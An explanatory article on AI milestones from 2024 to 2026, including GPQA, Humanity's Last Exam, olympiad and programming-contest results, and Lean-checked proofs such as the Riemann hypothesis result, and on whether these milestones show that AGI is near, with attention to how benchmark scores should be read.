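# Expert-level AI milestones of 2024 to 2026 and the argument that AGI is near

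## How expert-level results became an argument about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does only one kind of thing, however well. *Do we already have AGI?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, traces the term "AGI" to the researcher Ben Goertzel, around 2007. Between 2024 and 2026, large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, reached several standards that people associate with top human experts. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main mathematics contest for school students. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers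 open since 1859. Each of these is a milestone, meaning a dated result in which an AI system reaches or passes an expert standard that people already recognised.

Many people take the milestones as evidence that AGI is close. They argue that AI can now do what only top experts could do, that it could not do so about two years ago, and that human-level ability across the board must therefore be near. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He recalled that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and wrote that it was now making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. If exponential progress continues, which he granted is not certain, AI should be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. The Riemann proof strengthened the argument. In *The fallout from the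 proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

### Three premises

The argument depends on three premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true. First, the results must be real, meaning that the proofs are correct and the scores come from the systems' own work under fair conditions. Second, the results must reflect general ability rather than skill only at contests and proofs. Third, the pace must continue, since rapid progress up to 2026 implies little about 2028 if whatever drove it has run out.

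When a person can do hard tasks, it is usually safe to infer that they have general ability. Someone who can win an olympiad medal can almost certainly learn to run a small shop. But nobody infers general ability from a pocket calculator, even though it multiplies better than any person. Language models fall somewhere between people and calculators, and the disagreement is about where.

In a Scientific American interview, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), two members of the OpenAI team behind the 2025 olympiad result argued that it pointed to more general abilities. Alex Wei measured progress by how long a problem takes a person who is good at mathematics: a second or two for the fifth-grade sums of a couple of years before, around ten minutes for a question in an American high-school contest, and ninety minutes for an IMO problem. On this view, a wider trend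 towards longer tasks is easiest to see in mathematics. Sheryl Hsu argued that because a proof has no single number to compare with an answer key, a system that learns to write good proofs has begun to cope with the loosely specified work that people want done.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, draws a narrower conclusion from the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes the work of improving AI. A reader could accept this and still doubt that AGI is near, because a lot of human work has no definite test.

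In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (January 2026), Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who follows AI forecasts, collected reasons to doubt that AI would keep improving at the same pace. According to Wiblin, more than two-thirds of the recent improvement came from letting models work longer on each question, and the world lacked the computer chips to repeat that jump. He was not very confident in this reasoning, since AI companies had always found something else to scale up when one method stopped producing gains. The most famous proofs came later that year, so progress in mathematics, at least, did not stall.

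### What people mean by AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. AGI has several conflicting definitions and no generally accepted test.

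OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard depends on how many kinds of paid work a system can do better than humans, and a system that needs constant steering would not meet it.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's scale for AGI. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg also proposes a test for AGI. A system must pass a broad suite of ordinary human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

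Amodei avoids the term "AGI" and instead describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can act through a computer as a remote worker would.

How much the Riemann proof counts towards AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. It hardly counts under OpenAI's, because pure mathematics is a small part of paid work and because Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks on the proof. It counts even less towards Minimal AGI, which does not require proving famous theorems because most people cannot do it. A system could prove them and still fail at a task any office worker does routinely. The proof is direct evidence of progress towards Full AGI, because Legg requires exceptional achievements for Full AGI but not for Minimal AGI. Amodei also gives proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI can do. Legg expects Full AGI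 three to six years after Minimal AGI, but the milestones have arrived partly out of that order, so it is hard to tell from them how much of Minimal AGI is still missing.

### Reading a score

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score depends on many things besides the model.

A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1 gives it one try at each problem. Best-of-n gives it n tries and counts only the best one, or the one a selection step picks. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten, and its tries are independent. The chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the same model can score 10% or 88%. Real tries tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. If a program can recognise the correct attempt, users get the higher success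 rate at twenty times the cost. But if recognising it requires the answer key, a user without the key may get little more than the 10%.

Another thing to look for in a result is test-time compute, the computation a system spends while answering, on long chains of working or on many parallel attempts. Hsu told Scientific American that the OpenAI team raised it late in the project, from the equivalent of minutes to hours, and that the gains surprised them. This can be expensive. Wiblin mentions AI agents that cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer. If two scores cost very different amounts to produce, comparing them is not really a comparison of the two models.

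Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checking steps or helper agents. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive worlds whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's earlier reasoning available across requests, though the model itself was unchanged. The second score is also an example of saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates systems. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, warns against treating saturation as proof of AGI.

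Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It lets a model answer by recall instead of reasoning, and outsiders can rarely rule it out because companies do not publish what they train on. New questions reduce the risk, which is one reason a new olympiad paper each July is so useful. Open problems, which have no known solution, look safer still, although a solution may already exist in a forgotten paper.

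Last, someone has to decide what counts as correct. Many benchmarks check only a final answer, usually a number, which a model can reach through a bad argument or a lucky guess. Requiring a full proof rules that out, but a competent reader has to grade it. AI systems could not officially enter the 2025 IMO. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and gave them 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Because one lost point would have put the score below gold, it matters who the graders were and how strict they were. OpenAI posted the proofs online for others to examine.

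### Training on answers a computer can check

Nearly all the milestones belong to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first. A developer starts with an ordinary language model and uses reinforcement learning to train it on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check easily and reliably, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts, a checker marks each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the successful attempts becomes more likely. Wiblin explains that the model gets very little feedback, since it may produce hundreds of pages of working and get back a single "right" or "wrong", with no indication of which step mattered. Toby Ord, a researcher whose estimates Wiblin relies on, estimates that this training is perhaps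 one-millionth as efficient as learning from existing text. It still works, and it works best on tasks that are easy to check, which is also where most of the milestones are. Developers had hoped that the skill would spread by itself to messier work, but Wiblin concluded in January 2026 that it mostly had not. In his account, models became much better at mathematics and code without learning to book a flight, and the agents that did improve at such errands did so because their developers trained them on errands.

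### What Lean checks

The best check in mathematics is Lean, a programming language for proofs that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. An author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. If the kernel accepts the proof, people can know that the theorem holds without following the argument, which matters when an AI system produces millions of lines. The kernel does not check what the theorem means, and *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, strictly separates that question from whether the proof is valid. The same manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious code.

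Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n at least 3, and a natural way to write it in Lean is to say that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy the equation. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed and would reject only a purported proof of it. Real cases are harder to spot. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

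*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Buzzard suggests. A reader should ask if the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, if the code compiles, if what it proves is really that statement, and if the proof gets through only because of a bug in the kernel.

The last of these is a current concern. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it because of a programming error. An older version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of a separate error. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug. Lean has since gained several more kernels, including one with a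 mathematical proof of its own consistency, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The Riemann proof passed all four tests within a day of its release, with several independent checkers in agreement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Even then, a successful check in Lean does not show that an English proof is correct, because an AI system translating the proof may quietly change the argument to make it compile, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. Lean also does not measure whether a theorem is valuable. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that it will also certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

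### The cases in order

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Reasoning models reach expert scores on graduate-level science questions |
| 2024–2025 | AI systems catch up with the best competitive programmers |
| 2024–2026 | IMO problems: one point short of gold, then gold, then perfect scores |
| 2024–2026 | The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, rises from 2% to 94% |
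| 2025 | Developers and researchers announce scientific discoveries made with AI |
| 2026 | AI systems take on open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, including the unit distance conjecture |
| September 2026 | OpenAI announces a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI releases hundreds of papers on open problems at once |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

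## Graduate-level science questions

AI companies' use of the phrase "PhD-level" goes back largely to GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark), a multiple-choice test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted science questions that clever people outside the field could not answer by searching the web.

### GPQA and its Diamond subset

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other specialists in the same field, who had a PhD or were working towards one, then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* notes that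 many of the specialists' errors were slips on hard material and few were real disputes about the answer. Excluding the mistakes they later recognised raises their score to 74%.

Companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both specialist validators answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. Agreement between two specialists is some evidence that the answer key is right, which matters when ordinary readers cannot check it. But this filter also inflates the validators' scores on Diamond, so a fair human baseline requires experts who did not validate the questions. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists 65% as the expert score for Diamond in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, but that figure comes from the wider GPQA set.

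### From o1 to saturation

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond with one attempt per question, against 50.6% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI had also recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. This made o1 the first model to beat such a group, with a lead of about 15 questions out of 198.

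o1's scores varied widely by field. It scored 92.8% in physics but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, both slightly below the experts' overall average, though the experts may have found chemistry harder too. It beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by fewer than 8 in biology. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI had trained o1 to work through problems at length, which helps with long calculations but does little to make up for a missing fact.

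In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3 with a chart titled "PhD-level Science Questions". The programmer Simon Willison, who took live notes, recorded a score of 87.7% for o3 on Diamond. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists it beside 25.2% on FrontierMath and a competitive programming rating of 2727, which were also large jumps.

GPT-6 Astra now has the top score in Artificial Analysis' runs, 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. The last column of the table corrects for guessing. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among the four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. The column lists k. This is a simplification, since models and people can often rule out an option or two.

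| Who answered | Score on GPQA Diamond | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 50.6% | 34% |
| OpenAI's recruited PhDs (2024) | just under 70% | just under 60% |
| o1 (September 2024) | 77.3% | 70% |
| o3 (December 2024) | 87.7% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 96.3% | 95% |

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated". The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. The top three models on the final list in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* are within two questions of one another, so a few doubtful answer keys could decide their order. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions on which weaker models answer almost at random, while stronger ones tend to choose the same option, which the key marks wrong. The paper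 treats the keys as correct and the wrong options as well-made traps. That may be right, but someone without specialist knowledge can't check whether the keys are correct.

Companies do not seem to have inflated their scores by much. Epoch AI's *Self-reported GPQA* compared developers' scores for top models with Epoch's own runs and found no significant differences, with a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The comparison would not reveal contamination, which would raise both sets of scores.

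### Humanity's Last Exam

By late 2024 the best models were also scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older test covering 57 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI set out to build a test on which models would still do badly. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). The later version in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics, across more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

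Every submission first went to several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass with one correct answer, since that might be luck. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped refine these and cut them to 6,000, and a second round of approval produced the public set. The organisers kept another set private to detect models that had been tuned to the public questions.

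Early scores were very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. These scores alone are weak evidence of how far the models were from expert level, because the organisers had removed the questions those models could answer. DeepSeek R1's score is better evidence because that model wasn't used in the filtering. It still got only 8.5% on the text-only questions, so they were hard for other models too.

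One published sample question, from computer science, is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two tokens start at the two ends of a line. At each step, one token, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour of the other token's point, which may be the point it just left. The task is to identify the class of graphs for which this process always settles into one long-run pattern, in which every placement of the tokens is equally likely. The five options include regular graphs, in which every point has the same number of lines, and bipartite graphs, in which the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins different colours.

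A solver needs one standard fact from probability: if every move is as likely as its reverse, a uniform distribution over placements is stable. That condition holds here because, if the token that stays put has d neighbours, each possible move and its reverse both have probability 1/(2d). Regularity, which matters in many similar problems, is therefore irrelevant. The tokens must also be able to get from any placement to any other. They cannot if the graph is disconnected. They also cannot if it is bipartite, because each token always moves to a neighbour of the other and so never changes colour. A connected graph that is not bipartite contains a loop of odd length, which removes this restriction, so the answer is the connected non-bipartite graphs. The argument is short and uses undergraduate material, but it is easy to assume wrongly that the graph must be regular.

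Another sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. To answer it, a person must have dissected the bird or read the work of someone who has, because the number can't be worked out from general principles.

### The disputed answers

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the official answers looked wrong, so it had experts check them. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answer for 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in those fields. FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the benchmark.

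Filtering out questions that models answer correctly could raise the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models answer 85% of the sound questions correctly. The filter removes those and leaves about 140 sound questions. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain, because a correct answer to them does not match the key. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 26%. Expert review should then catch many of them, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The Nature paper confirms that reviewers did not have to verify the full solution.

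The makers had audited the questions in two rounds before release. They had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions, sent disputes back to the question writers, and removed or revised the kinds of question that caused problems. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. After FutureHouse's criticism, they also reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement with about 18% of the answers. This rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They also argued that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, so a reviewer would not find them in the literature.

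The argument about laboratory experience is a fair defence of the individual answers, but it makes the benchmark harder to interpret. If an unpublished experiment contradicts the literature, a model that knows the literature perfectly is marked wrong. Even the makers' own estimate, that 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, is high. If it is correct, someone who knew all the true answers would score only about 85%.

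The two organisations have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in late October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on it, 68%, and GPT-6 Astra had 64%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 25.3% that GPT-5 got on the original set in 2025, but progress on the original was also fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts a gain of 30 percentage points in one year. Both leading models got 78% of the HLE-Diamond reasoning questions right. On the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 got 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%, so most of the questions they missed tested knowledge of facts like the hummingbird's tendons.

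This is some evidence against the complaint in *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, which compares GPQA to an information-retrieval test. If models answered such tests mainly by retrieval, the knowledge questions should be the easier half.

### What "PhD-level" covers

OpenAI said from the start that beating the recruited experts meant only that o1 was "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". Others drew broader conclusions. Andrew White, a chemist at FutureHouse who later co-wrote the audit, said o1 had ended a disappointing year and a half in which chatbots had hardly improved at supporting scientific work. After the o3 announcement, *Just how big of a deal is OpenAI's o3 model anyway?* (Buntz, 2024) reported that a growing number of observers expected computers to take over more technical work, including "Ph.D.-level science". The *AI Index Report*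 cites the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam under a heading about AI surpassing human-level performance.

The obvious objection is that real science rarely comes as a short question with a known answer. On a test, someone has already picked the problem and supplied what is needed to solve it. A working scientist has to decide what is worth asking, run experiments that often fail, and notice when a result is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam accepts most of this, stating that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

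Their own data show that the models judge their own accuracy poorly, which bears on whether they can notice errors. They asked each model to state its confidence with each answer, then compared that confidence with its actual success rate. The typical gap was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and still 50 for GPT-5. In research, that much confidence in wrong answers would waste a lot of laboratory time.

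A high score on expert questions also doesn't guarantee competence at easier tasks. The Epoch AI newsletter that declared GPQA saturated also described a small experiment in which staff labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each one. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which people seem to finish in well under half an hour. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Most of the errors were in visual perception, which GPQA does not test.

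The best reply to the objection is that earlier systems failed even the short questions. GPT-4 knew the answer to perhaps a fifth of Diamond in 2023, and a system with that little knowledge of science could not have done research, however well it planned or checked its work. That lack of knowledge is mostly gone. The scores do not show how many other obstacles remain or how quickly they will be overcome.

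Newer benchmarks are somewhat closer to research. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 scientific tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer, and GPT-6 Astra leads it with 63%, according to Artificial Analysis. This is lower than the 96.3% on GPQA Diamond partly because a task counts only if the work passes all its tests. The tasks also take many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. They still differ from research in that experts chose the problems and wrote the tests in advance.

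## Competitive programming

Competitive programming mostly avoids the problem with Humanity's Last Exam, which depends on answer keys that experts dispute. Contestants submit a program, and the organisers' computer runs it on a large set of hidden test cases. The program passes if it gives the right output on all of them within the time limit.

### What the contests reward

The website Codeforces runs frequent contests and gives each entrant a rating similar to an Elo rating in chess. If two contestants have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that A finishes ahead of B is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A contestant rated 400 points above another should therefore finish ahead about ten times in eleven. Problems have ratings too, and a contestant whose rating equals a problem's has an even chance of solving it.

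At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students compete individually on six problems over two five-hour days. Each problem is worth 100 points divided among subtasks, so a program that is too slow for large inputs still earns some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

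The ICPC (International Collegiate Programming Contest) has stricter rules. Four teams win gold at its World Finals, where university teams of three share one computer for five hours. A program that fails a single test earns no credit. Ties go to the team with the lower total time, which includes a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solves.

AtCoder, a Japanese site, invites about a dozen of the world's best programmers to its World Tour Finals. Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers, like those at the IOI and ICPC. In the heuristic division, contestants spend many hours improving their programs for one optimisation problem that nobody expects to solve perfectly, so steady experimentation matters more than a single insight.

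### One problem and its hidden tests

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem from an AtCoder contest for beginners. The input is two strings of zeros and ones, S and T, with T no longer than S. The task is to find the smallest number of digits to change in T so that it appears somewhere inside S. If S is 00010 and T is 110, T can be placed in three positions, where it differs from S in two, three and one digits, so the answer is 1.

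The obvious program tries every placement and counts the differences. It is correct but too slow. When S has a million digits and T has half a million, it makes about 250 billion comparisons, which takes minutes, and the time limit is three seconds. A faster solution treats the digits as numbers s and t. The expression s(1 − t) + (1 − s)t equals 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they agree, so adding it up along T gives the number of differences for that placement. Sums of products like this, taken over all placements, are called a convolution. A standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, computes them together in a small fraction of the time.

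The tests catch both wrong programs and slow ones. A program that skips the last placement prints 2 on the small example above, and one that compares digit by digit runs out of time on the long strings. Contestants can't see the tests, so they can't just store the answers. The judge accepts any method that works.

This makes the tests very useful for training. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA used them for reinforcement learning on a small model, Nano-CC. At each step the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, and a computer ran all 1,024. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. A problem gives no signal if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, so the model learns only from problems it solves on some attempts but not others.

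Nano-CC's score on the IOI 2025 problems rose from 130 to 280 out of 600 when it was trained to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 291. OpenAI's own models gained much more from reinforcement learning.

### From AlphaCode to o3

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) generated up to a million programs per problem and used hand-made rules to pick ten to submit. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this approach with simply training a model for longer. In the paper's simulated Codeforces contests, GPT-4o had a rating of 808, better than 11% of competitors, and o1 reached 1673, better than 89%.

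For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming to produce o1-ioi, and built a procedure for selecting which of its programs to submit. The system handled each subtask separately and generated 10,000 candidate programs. The model also wrote generators for random test inputs and checks that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. The system ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs into clusters, since they were probably the same solution in different code. It ranked the clusters with a learned scoring function, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same cluster. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

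Under the same time and submission limits as the students, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random for each problem would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure helped. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The system had therefore already written programs good enough for gold, but its selection procedure failed to pick them out within the students' submission limit.

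OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, with the 50-submission limit and a much simpler procedure. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and the team submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation. They scored 395.64, well above the gold-medal threshold. o3 had learned during training to check its own work. It would often write a slow but simple program, run it on small random inputs, and compare its answers with those of the fast program. On the string problem, that would mean checking the Fourier version against the one that tries every placement.

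The paper presents this as evidence that training can replace hand-designed strategies. That seems right for the elaborate strategies, but o3 still benefited from many attempts. It earned its Codeforces rating of 2724, in the 99.8th percentile, by generating 1,162 programs per problem and submitting up to ten chosen by a learned scoring function. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, yet o3's first submission passed. The rating therefore measures a system that includes a very good selector. According to the paper, o3 ranked among the top 200 active Codeforces competitors, but the very best humans still solved more problems.

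### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng and colleagues, a group that includes olympiad medallists, doubted that models had caught up with elite programmers. By April 2025 their benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, held 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. To limit contamination, they collected each problem during its contest, before solutions appeared online. The easy tier covers problems rated up to 2000, the medium tier covers those up to 3000, and the hard tier covers those above 3000, which more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve.

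In a mid-2025 study, no model solved any of the hard problems. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53% of the medium problems and 83% of the easy ones with one attempt at each. Allowing ten attempts per problem raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting from 1793 to 2334, but it still solved no hard problems.

The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm itself and 25 fewer in coding it. Models did well on problems that call for standard techniques, such as the string problem, and much worse on those that depend on spotting something new. Extra reasoning hardly helped with the second kind, and the paper raised the question of whether this was an inherent limit of the method.

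The zero on the hard tier was partly due to the test conditions, since the models could not run code and o3 was not among them. In OpenAI's own breakdown, o3 solved three of 22 Codeforces problems rated above 3000, using code execution and its ten selected submissions. This result still supports the medallists' main point that most problems at this level were out of reach.

The gap narrowed fast. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro had reached 53% by the end of 2025. This score is probably for the hard tier, since Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which would have been odd for tiers where models already scored above 50%. In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues measured 83.8% on the whole benchmark for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with one attempt per problem.

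Smaller models remain weak on the hard tier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a small NVIDIA model scored between 0% and about 2% on it. The same model reached gold level on the IOI 2025 problems, scoring 439.28 against a threshold of 438.3, with up to 2,000 generated programs to choose from. A system that gets that many tries can therefore reach IOI gold without being able to solve the hardest contest problems.

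### The contests of 2025 and 2026

| Contest | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| IOI 2025 | Sixth-best score | First to fifth |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | First, by a wide margin | Second |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
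| IOI 2026 | 535.4 points (unofficial) | 498.27 points |

In 2025, a human narrowly won the ten-hour AtCoder heuristic final. OpenAI's model led for most of the contest before Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, overtook it. He won by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions*. OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division, for which its models were not yet good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

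An OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), according to Hsu in *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's o1-ioi had placed in the middle of the field. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues complained in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) that companies often kept the methods behind such results secret. They reached gold level on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and published their method, which generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour and picks from the clusters.

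OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* (2025). GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, which would have placed it second among the 139 teams.

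Neither company was an official contestant. Gemini worked remotely under the organisers' guidance, and Willison notes that it started ten minutes after the teams. OpenAI sent its programs to an official ICPC judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). OpenAI's system had the same five hours as the students and could run code but not access the internet. But the rules did not equalise computing power, and a team of three with one computer can't work on twelve problems at once.

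In 2026 OpenAI's systems won both AtCoder finals. OpenAI sponsored the event, and its systems competed against the human finalists in exhibition matches. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first. The AI won the heuristic final even though the organisers had picked a problem that they thought would favour people. Dębiak told Understanding AI that humans would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. The final ranking used new test inputs, so the system could not have won by tuning its program to the inputs used for the provisional scores.

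The algorithm final is stronger evidence about insight. Dębiak describes AtCoder's problems there as very heavy on thinking and fairly easy to implement. Zheng and colleagues had found models weakest on similar problems a year before. OpenAI's system solved three of the five problems quickly, a fourth after about three hours, and the last later in the seven-hour contest. No human solved more than three. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said that the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold that let it use more computation, so the medallists' suspicion of an inherent limit looks wrong.

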